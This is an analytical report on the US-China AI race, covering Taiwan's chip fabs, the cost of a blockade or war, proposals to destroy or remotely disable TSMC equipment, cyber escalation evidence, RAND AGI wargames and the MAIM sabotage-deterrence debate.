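| First fab | Making 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's | Higher output |
| Second fab | Tools due to arrive from the fourth quarter | 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027 |
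| Third fab | Not yet ready for tools | Tools due in September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation | Construction |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No public production date |
| Advanced packaging | Planned | CoWoS by 2029 |

If Taiwan's supply stopped now, TSMC could keep making 4-nanometre processors in Arizona, but it could not package most of them into working AI chips. Other packaging companies have only about 5% of the market. TSMC also could not make Nvidia's newer Rubin processors in Arizona, because they need a 3-nanometre process. AMD (2026) plans to produce its latest server processors there on a 2-nanometre process, but those are general-purpose chips that run alongside AI processors and cannot replace them.

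TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, including $100 billion added in July, as James (2026) reported in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, because labour and water are short and AI is developing quickly. The packaging date supports that view, since until about 2029 more Arizona fabs would mostly mean more wafers to send to Taiwan for packaging.

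### How much would a year's lost supply delay AI?

Existing chips would keep running if the supply of new ones stopped, so the delay depends on how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had passed the computing power of 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were added that year, and the amount added has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the world would add about 25 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 62.5 million in 2027.

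Suppose Taiwan's supply stops on 1 January 2027 and 90% of the year's new chips are lost. The other 10% allows for chips that have already left Taiwan and for packaging elsewhere.

| Millions of H100 equivalents | No attack | 90% of new chips lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | 40 |
| Added in 2027 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 102.5 | 46.25 |
| Growth over the year | 2.56-fold | 1.16-fold |

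AI also improves because researchers find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale and estimates that developers can match this year's results next year with about a sixth of the computing power.

The two kinds of growth multiply. Without an attack, effective computing power would grow in 2027 by a factor of 2.56 × 6, or about 15.4. With the chips lost, it would grow by a factor of 1.16 × 6, or about 6.9. If the slower pace continued, AI developers would reach the 15.4-fold level in about 17 months (12 × ln 15.4 ÷ ln 6.9), five months later than planned.

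The weakest assumption in this calculation is that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. In the example, too, they account for about two thirds of the planned progress on a logarithmic scale. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips.

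| Yearly improvement in algorithms after the cutoff | Time to reach the 12-month goal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold, as before | 17 months | 5 months |
| Fourfold | 21 months | 9 months |
| Threefold | 26 months | 14 months |

Research would be unlikely to collapse, at least at first, because the labs would have slightly more compute than before the attack and could move chips from serving customers to research. But if each new improvement requires larger experiments than the last, research would slow when compute stopped growing. A delay of five to nine months seems more plausible than one of fourteen, though nobody has measured how algorithmic progress responds to a sudden shortage of chips.

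A five-month delay is slightly shorter than the lead Dan Wang thought American models had. A second year like the first would double the delay to ten months, enough to erase that lead if Chinese labs kept their usual pace. But they might slow down too, because they also use Nvidia chips.

A one-year cutoff would do little to close the gap in computing power. Suppose the United States starts with nine times as much as China, the higher of the estimates given earlier, or 9 units to China's 1. It would normally add 14 units over the year, but after the attack it adds only 1.4. If China's own fabs add a twenty-fifth of the usual 14 units, China goes from 1 unit to about 1.6. The United States would have 10.4 units, still almost seven times as much as China.

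### Blockade, missile strike or invasion?

The length of the cutoff would depend on how China attacked. In a blockade, Taiwan's fabs could survive undamaged, but they need imported fuel and materials and would have no way to ship their chips. China might begin with a step that looked less like an act of war, such as requiring every ship to pass a Chinese customs inspection. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks. If the fabs had stood idle, exports could take months to resume after the blockade.

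Missile strikes on the fabs would cause a much longer interruption. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first fab began production in late 2024. Rebuilding in Taiwan might go faster because the engineers and suppliers are already there, but dozens of new production lines would need tools at once, and ASML could not quickly replace a large number of EUV machines. The labs might lose well over a year of progress, even if Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants increased output.

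An invasion of Taiwan could stop production at its chip plants even if China didn't target them. Many military targets are close to industrial areas, so even accurate strikes could damage the plants. China might also cut the power supply and the undersea cables, and engineers might refuse to go to work under bombardment.

| Action | Effect on the fabs | Recovery | World cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
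| Blockade | Production stops, but the buildings and tools may survive | Months after the blockade ends | 5.3% of GDP, or about $5.9 trillion |
| Missile strikes on the fabs | Tools and clean rooms destroyed | Years | Not modelled separately |
| Invasion, with a US-China war | Damage, power cuts and loss of staff and foreign support | Probably years | 9.6% of GDP, or $10.6 trillion |

The two cost estimates are from Bloomberg Economics and combine the effects of lost chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. For simplicity, both scenarios last a year, although a real blockade would probably end sooner and a war might last only a few months. The war scenario also assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

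A strike that destroyed all the fabs would probably cost at least as much as a blockade, because most of the blockade's cost comes from lost chips. The losses would also last longer, and the total would depend on whether the strike led to war.

Other estimates use different scenarios and vary widely, but all put the cost in the trillions of dollars. Full economic sanctions on China by the G7 could cost the world $3 trillion, according to research that Magnier described in *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war*. Collins and Erickson (2024) suggest in *Annexation of Taiwan* that a major loss of Taiwanese chips could cause economic losses as large as those of the Second World War.

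For a government deciding whether to attack, the division of the losses matters more than the total.

| Fall in GDP in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |

On these figures, a blockade would hurt China's economy almost three times as much as America's. The model may understate American losses, because it leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may underestimate how far AI companies' shares would fall. Even so, China would have to accept a severe recession, and a one-year blockade would leave the United States far ahead in compute.

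### Is the silicon shield becoming a target?

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. China might hold back because it needs the chips itself, or because it expects the United States to fight for them. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, told *60 Minutes* that "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking" because the company supplies so much of the world, but only if that person's priority is economic well-being (broadcast in Taiwan by PTS News). Lee Hsi-min, a former head of Taiwan's armed forces, thought an invasion was a matter of time.

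Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American chip controls have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. China can no longer buy the best chips that Taiwan makes, so it would lose less if the plants stopped. Meanwhile, American AI companies depend on those plants more than ever. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a decisive breakthrough and that they could not catch up, they could take Taiwan both to gain the island and to cut off their rival's chips.

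They add that the opportunity will not last. They expect the United States to depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, but once TSMC can make and package enough chips abroad, an attack will do much less to slow American AI. China would therefore have a reason to act while the dependence lasts, a version of the closing window in the theory of preventive war. Several military and political dates also fall before 2030. Xi has told the armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

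In the worked example, if factories outside Taiwan could make and package half of the world's AI chips, a year's loss of Taiwanese supply would delay AI by about two months instead of five. Attacking before then would therefore gain China about three more months of delay. That is a weak reason to start a war unless Chinese leaders think an intelligence explosion is about to begin. The gain would be greater if China destroyed the fabs, but it would then have no chip industry to take over.

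Moving chip production abroad could also affect whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that the United States should not fight a nuclear-armed China to protect chip plants. He worries that TSMC's investment in Arizona will give Washington a larger economic stake in Taiwan and help draw it into a war. In the long run, the investment could have the opposite effect, because once Arizona can package its own chips, Americans will have less to lose if Taiwan falls. China might then be less afraid that they would intervene, so although the move abroad weakens one motive for an attack, it may also weaken a deterrent.

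Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decisions about Taiwan, and they note that Chinese leaders may think the excitement about AGI is overblown. Their argument depends on those leaders coming to expect a lasting American lead, and the public evidence from 2026 does not show that they do.

### Why China might hold back

China still needs Taiwan's chips, although much less for AI than for everything else. Taiwan makes 31% of the world's less advanced processors and most of the advanced ones, and Chinese factories put both into phones, cars and machinery. Bloomberg Economics expects China to lose 30% of its chip supply in a war, even if it halted its own chip exports. A war would also threaten China's production of AI chips, because its fabs rely on foreign parts and servicing that would probably stop.

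China's dependence on Taiwan's chips may be shrinking. Chinese regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at overseas plants, including TSMC's. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as a sign that China does not want Taiwan for its fabs, since it would make little sense to plan for an industry without TSMC while preparing to seize it. That is a good argument against China attacking to capture the fabs, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because China would lose less by cutting off Taiwan's chips if it had stopped using them.

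China probably could not run captured fabs for long. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued in 2022 that TSMC needs components from around the world to produce high-end chips, Tom's Hardware reported. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would make its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. China could therefore take the chips away from the United States much more easily than get them for itself.

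China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949, long before TSMC existed, and Xi presents unification as part of his legacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were a poor farming society. If so, a lead in AI is unlikely to cause an attack that China would not otherwise make. But the chip industry is also unlikely to deter an attack, so the silicon shield may never have protected Taiwan much.

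AI could still affect the timing. A Chinese government that had already decided to use force at some point might act sooner if it expected AI to make American weapons much better. It might also prefer to act before plants in Arizona could package chips. Neither consideration would matter to a government content to wait, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from the political dispute.

An attack could also fail. Bloomberg Economics thinks China could probably overcome Taiwan's own defences, but that an American intervention could prevent it from winning. Failure would be a disaster for the Chinese Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. China's plan depends on winning quickly, while American strategy is to prolong the fighting until the invasion breaks down, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Dobell (2026) discusses in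 *What a Taiwan war would mean*. A long war would be especially bad for China if it hoped to catch up in AI, because its armed forces would compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers.

China also cannot be sure that the United States would stay out. Trump has questioned why America should defend Taiwan but has kept the official policy of not saying whether it would. In May 2026, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. A missile attack on the fabs alone would carry some of the risks of an invasion without giving China control of the island, and it would probably turn Taiwanese opinion even further against unification. Collins and Erickson expect Beijing to try to capture much of Taiwan's industry intact. A deliberate strike on the fabs fits China's political aims worse than any other way it might cut off the chips, although it would also do the most to slow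 American AI.

### Would the United States or Taiwan destroy the fabs?

The best-known proposal to destroy the plants comes from the American side and is meant to prevent an invasion. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) start from the view that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it, so American threats to stop an invasion are losing credibility. They propose that Washington and Taipei instead threaten to make the conquest worthless by destroying the plants.

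The main threat McKinney and Harris propose is to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades Taiwan. In 2020, China made only 6% of the chips it used, and TSMC was its most important supplier. Losing TSMC's chips during a war would cripple China's high-tech industry, and the damage would last for years after the fighting. McKinney and Harris suggest that a confirmed invasion should trigger the destruction automatically, so that Beijing could not hope for a last-minute change of mind. The United States would also plan to evacuate the engineers who run the fabs. Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines during the Second World War if Germany invaded.

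The plan also calls for Taiwan to prepare for guerrilla war and for the United States and its allies to prepare sanctions. Washington would reassure Beijing that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan, to make the current situation easier for China to tolerate. McKinney and Harris even suggest that Taiwan publicise plans to fire missiles at Chinese chip plants, including SMIC's in Shanghai. That threat would be more relevant to a government worried about Chinese AI, since SMIC makes the processors for Huawei's AI chips.

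Threatening to destroy TSMC's plants makes much less sense as a deterrent in an AI race than it did in 2021. China's AI companies now get few advanced chips from Taiwan, while American labs get nearly all of theirs there. If Taiwan blew up the plants, it would harm American AI just as a Chinese saboteur might want to. The wider Chinese economy would still suffer badly, so the threat could have some deterrent value, but a Chinese leader who cared mainly about AI might welcome the plants' destruction.

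Credibility is another weakness, as McKinney and Harris acknowledge. Once Chinese forces had landed, Taiwan's leaders would have to decide whether to destroy the industry on which their people would depend after the war. An automatic mechanism would remove that choice, but an error or false alarm could then destroy the fabs in peacetime. The plan also depends on China not treating American involvement as an act of war.

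Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea whenever it has come up. In October 2022, Bloomberg cited an unnamed American official who said the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its facilities. Chen denied that any such plans were being prepared, Taiwan News reported, and the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said no military exercise had included evacuating TSMC's engineers.

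The idea returned in May 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton spoke of warning China that "we're gonna blow up TSMC" if it invaded. According to Liberty Times Net, he went on to say that the idea was an example and not necessarily the best strategy, and began to explain how Taiwanese people felt about it. News reports often left this out. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected immediately. Chiu then said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News.

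Writing from Taiwan, Hioe (2023) pointed out that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war, and that Taiwan's military would be expected to resist it. Hioe objected more broadly that Americans discuss the fabs as if Taiwan had no say. Chinese officials have used the discussion to make the same point. In March 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want peace while secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". If enough Taiwanese people believed him, the threat to the fabs might make them less willing to fight, and so make an invasion easier.

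The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC could also weaken Taiwan's defence during the war, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles. The article prefers a chip embargo on China. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks demolition is unnecessary, because American companies could stop servicing the machines in captured fabs. Both alternatives would leave the buildings standing, so Taiwan could resume production if it survived or regained its freedom.

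ASML may be able to stop the most important machines much faster. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. Two of the sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that the shut-off would work. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

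A remote shut-off would be more credible than explosives because ASML could use it from the Netherlands at the first sign of an invasion, without asking Taiwan to demolish its own factories. It would also do less permanent harm if ASML could later turn the machines back on. But it would not protect American AI, because the disabled machines could not make chips for American companies either. It might also create a new weakness, since a hacker who gained control of the shut-off could stop production at TSMC's most advanced fabs without a military attack.

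## When do economic and cyber measures turn into war?

No trade restriction or cyberattack has so far led to a war between nuclear powers. Governments usually answer export controls with more export controls, and cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks of their own. The measures most likely to break this pattern are an embargo that would soon cripple the target's armed forces and a cyberattack that kills people.

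### The escalation ladder

Strategists often picture the path from a dispute to a war as a ladder, with each rung a more severe act than the one below. The best-known version, in the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation*, has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show to all-out nuclear war. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups.

Kahn's escalation ladder puts economic gestures on the second rung and a worldwide embargo or blockade on the twentieth, above a large conventional war and just below the first local use of nuclear weapons. A licence requirement for gallium exports clearly belongs near the bottom, but a complete cutoff of a country's chip supply would be much harder to place.

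The economist Thomas Schelling explained that some thresholds hold because rivals in a conflict can seldom negotiate limits, so they tend to settle on ones that both can recognise without discussion. Britain and Germany kept poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, and "no gas" was a far simpler rule than "a little gas" would have been. The line between hacking and bombing is also easy to see, but no such obvious line separates tolerable hacking from intolerable hacking.

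| Step | What is new about it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and export licences | Economic cost | US-China trade exchange, autumn 2025 |
| Near-total embargo on a vital good | Threat to the target's armed forces or economy | Oil embargo on Japan, 1941 |
| Hidden access to infrastructure | Preparation for harm | Volt Typhoon |
| Sabotage of machines | Physical damage | Stuxnet |
| Sabotage that kills people | Deaths | No clear case between major powers |
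| Strike on a data centre in a third country | Open use of force | Iran's attacks in the Gulf, 2026 |
| Strike on a data centre in a nuclear power's homeland | Risk of nuclear retaliation | None |

The order of steps is approximate, and a state can skip some. Proponents of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) have their own escalation ladder for AI projects. Any such ladder can mislead if it suggests that both sides agree on where an act belongs. An attacker may consider damaging a cooling system a minor step, while the victim sees it as an attack on its most important national project.

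### The oil embargo of 1941

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and got about 80% of its oil from the United States. The US government had already restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed US permission to pay for anything it bought from America.

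Roosevelt said he planned to keep some oil flowing under case-by-case licences. But the officials in charge would not release the money, and within weeks the freeze had become a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed restrictions too. Historians still disagree about how much of this Roosevelt intended.

Japan had perhaps two years' supply of oil, and less if it fought, so each month of negotiation made its navy weaker. Its fleet was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941, but the American navy was growing fast, and Japanese planners expected the figure to drop to 30% by 1944. An imperial conference in September set a deadline for diplomacy. In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, but the United States wanted its forces out of China as well. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and soon captured the oilfields of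 the Dutch East Indies.

Japan already had plans for an empire before the embargo, and the shift in naval power gave it a reason to act early even without one. But the embargo put a deadline on Japan's gradual decline, and meant that Japan could avoid war only by a retreat its leaders would not accept.

Chip controls resemble the embargo in two ways. They can make a rival expect to be weaker later, which is the source of the commitment problem, and officials can make them harsher through licensing decisions than a leader announced. China's slow mineral licences have the second feature too. The comparison fails on other points:

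- **Stocks.** Ships burn oil, and a navy without it cannot sail. Chips keep working after the supply of new ones stops, and so do data centres after a mineral cutoff.
- **Coverage.** Japan lost nearly all its foreign oil at once. China still makes its own AI chips, smuggles others and rents computing abroad. The United States can still get many minerals through other countries or in finished products.
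- **What war could gain.** Japan could capture oilfields and use them. China probably could not run captured Taiwanese fabs for long, and the United States could hardly solve a rare-earth shortage by invading Jiangxi.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Japan's leaders hoped that a long war would persuade the United States to settle. No Chinese or American leader could count on a long war staying conventional.

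The difference in stocks seems most important. A general who will run out of fuel in eighteen months has a deadline, whereas a government that will have fewer new chips than its rival has a growing disadvantage. That disadvantage could still become a deadline if the government believed an intelligence explosion was close.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* puts more emphasis on the risk of gradual escalation. It describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. The trade dispute of autumn 2025 eased instead, with both governments suspending their newest measures within weeks. But each had something the other wanted. If China no longer expected concessions on chips, it would have less reason to limit its response to mineral export curbs.

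### Have cyberattacks led to military retaliation?

To see when cyber measures turn into war, researchers have listed known cyber incidents between states and checked what followed. Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover* covers 110 incidents from 2001 to 2011. Only three were connected to wider international tensions, which fall far short of a military response. A Cato Institute study of cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 also found restraint. Few attacks aimed for a dramatic or decisive effect, and attacks neither provoked nor deterred further ones.

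A later version of the main dataset has 433 incidents. According to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61% were espionage and 28% were simple disruptions, such as knocking a website offline. The remaining incidents, about 11% or 48 in total, were more serious. Brandon Valeriano and a few co-authors produced most of this evidence, so the studies are not really independent tests.

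The small number of serious attacks limits what anyone can conclude. Suppose none of the 48 had led to military retaliation. With a true risk of 6% per attack, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no retaliation. At that risk, the five attacks that the follower needed in the earlier sabotage example would carry about a 27% chance of at least one military response. The real risk is probably much lower, because 27% is close to the highest figure consistent with the record, but a 27% chance is too high to ignore when the victim has nuclear weapons.

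The data also include only operations that governments chose to carry out. A state that expects to be bombed in response will usually call off the operation, so the data are better evidence about attacks that looked safe than about attacks on a rival's most valuable AI project.

Most individual cases also suggest that cyberattacks tend not to lead to armed conflict. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force, although American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The best-known counterexample is from May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging heavy fire, and Hamas could not threaten Israel the way a nuclear power could.

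### What surveys and simulations add

*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) used simulations and surveys about hypothetical crises to test whether cyber operations make leaders more willing to use military force. Given a range of ways to respond to a military crisis, participants more often used cyber options to calm it, because these let them act without using military force. Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off airstrikes on Iran but go ahead with a cyberattack fits this finding well.

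In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with attacks that had similar effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force if the attacker had used computers. This suggests that people react to the kind of weapon as well as to the harm, much as Schelling would have expected.

A cyberattack seems more likely to lead to retaliation if it kills people. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed television reports of invented attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. The public doesn't decide whether to retaliate, but a president would find it hard to ignore such a reaction.

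It is much less clear whether AI changes any of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which the designers randomly varied the level of the rival's AI. The difference had no observable effect on the players' strategies. That is reassuring about AI as one more military technology, but it is weak evidence about a rival on the verge of dominance, the situation RAND has tried to simulate.

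### RAND's AGI exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are two-hour simulations of a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior American officials who advise the president on national security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The participants hear about a crisis, consider options prepared by their staffs, and recommend one to the president.

Rich Girven of RAND reports that the organisation ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, and they spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing.

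*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

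The players could help American companies, act against the Chinese programme or seek an understanding with Beijing. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving the labs access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, because both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement might be wrong.

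What the players believed about AGI shaped how far they would go:

| Belief | Recommendation it favoured |
|---|---|
| The first state to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | A more aggressive response, bypassing the government's usual procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater threat than unsafe AI | Measures to slow China or speed up American work |
| Unsafe AI is the greater threat | An understanding with China, even if the American lead shrinks |

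"Aggressive" here covers steps, not necessarily military, that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. The link between aggressive steps and beliefs about AGI supports the earlier RAND study by Burdette and Demelash. But the beliefs were not randomly assigned, unlike the rival's AI in the CSIS study, so people who already favoured confronting China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

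The wish to bypass normal procedures is the more worrying result. Those procedures are slow partly because agencies check one another's evidence. A government that skipped these checks because it thought it had only weeks to act would be more likely to respond to a false report.

Two Moonshots has only an American committee, so it cannot show how China would react to the players' choices. Intelligence Rising, a game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, has teams for rival governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its designers have grown more concerned about governments using force when they fall behind. Their findings draw on facilitators' experience running 43 games over four years.

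Neither set of games is a good basis for a forecast. Girven says RAND's aim is "not prediction but preparedness". The designers choose the crisis, and that choice determines much of the result. Players told that China may have AGI in a year are less free to conclude that AGI is far off. They also know the crisis will be over in two hours.

Small samples add to the problem. If players chose force in two of six runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among similar groups would run from about 4% to 78%. An article in War on the Rocks therefore argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, which makes the discussion afterwards especially important. Two Moonshots is likewise most useful for identifying a belief that could push officials towards riskier choices. It does not estimate the odds of war.

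### How a limited act could spread

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulation from the 2010s that Swaine helped organise. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team misread the move and thought the carrier was now in an ideal position to attack, because it was harder to hit.

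Protecting an AI project could cause the same confusion. If the United States moved its best models to guarded underground sites after a sabotage attempt, Beijing might conclude that Washington was getting ready to use them. An export rule meant to close a loophole could also look like the start of a full embargo, particularly during a military crisis.

**Wrong attribution.** Doubt about who is responsible for an attack usually slows the response. In a series of cyber games reported in the Republic of Agora (2025), players made more hesitant decisions when they were less certain that a government was involved. In the game about Russia, one security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed independent activists, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Even so, the attack was so severe that some players were ready to accuse Russia publicly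 and begin retaliating.

A government that retaliated whenever it was 90% sure who had attacked it would probably punish the wrong country eventually. Over five unrelated attacks, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 41%. RAND has run another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. In it, the same kind of committee faces a cyberattack of unknown origin.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A call through that channel could help after an accident, but it would be less useful after sabotage, because a guilty government would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would.

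In June 2017, Russian military hackers distributed the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread beyond Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. Despite the scale of the damage, the United States and its allies responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges rather than military force.

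The harm from an attack on AI infrastructure could spread dangerously beyond AI developers. Many data centres also serve banks, hospitals and government offices, and attacking a site in a third country would bring another government into the dispute. If an attacker cut the power to a data centre and a nearby hospital lost electricity too, patients could die. Judging by Shandler and colleagues' experiment, those deaths would create more public demand for retaliation than the loss of the data centre.

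## Can the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage could make a government more cautious about racing to superintelligence, but it probably would not stop one that expected a decisive advantage. For the threat to work, the rival would have to notice the race in time, be able to do enough damage, and convince the leading country beforehand that it was willing to risk a war.

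*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

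### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a form of MAIM exists by default. If a rival is about to build superintelligence, a state's survival is threatened either way, because the rival might control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. They expect the state to disable the project rather than wait to see which happens.

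They also think states can sabotage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

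A state would not have to start by bombing anything. MAIM has its own escalation ladder, which gives the leader several chances to back down:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out how far the rival's project has got |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, even if the victim notices |
| Physical attack | Striking the data centre |
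| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI |

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also raises grimmer possibilities, such as assassinating leading AI researchers or detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck its electronics. He thinks each is much less likely than a cyberattack.

Left to itself, this situation could be very unstable, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to steady it:

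- Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider threatening and how they might respond.
- They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation.
- They would keep spying on each other and maintain the ability to sabotage.
- They would eventually allow inspections, partly to avoid attacks on data centres that only run consumer services.

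Leaving one's own project exposed to sabotage has a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to retaliation.

### When does sabotage pay?

A state that is behind gains from sabotage if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the attacker's rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, q is the chance that the attack prevents this, L is the loss the attacker would avoid, and C is the expected loss from retaliation.

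Suppose L is 100, C is 10 and q is 0.5. If p is 0.1, the expected benefit of an attack is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which is less than C, so the attack is not worthwhile. If p is 0.5, the expected benefit is 25 and the attack is worthwhile. With these values, attacking becomes worthwhile once the state thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 20%.

C has to include the risk of unlikely disasters. If the harm from a nuclear war is 1,000, ten times the harm from losing the race, then a 1% chance of war alone makes C equal 10, and a 5% chance makes it 50. With C at 50, sabotage would only break even for a state that was certain its rival was about to win.

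L is just as uncertain. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with AGI, which implies a much smaller loss. Fear of losing control implies a larger one, because a state might want to stop a project even if it trusted the government behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives. If a first strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy and failure brings destruction worth D, then, ignoring fixed costs, striking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than D × (1 − π) ÷ π. The prize has to be worth more than D if the strike has a 50% chance of working, and more than nine times D if it has a 10% chance. In the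 paper's model of an AGI race, by contrast, a state that waits loses everything, because the winner dominates it completely and it can't retaliate. The paper's conclusion depends on that assumption, which Fearon rejects.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone gets superintelligence. If it does, he puts the chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and if they do, the chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war at 60%. The chance that all three happen is then about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were 50%, the result would be about 13%.

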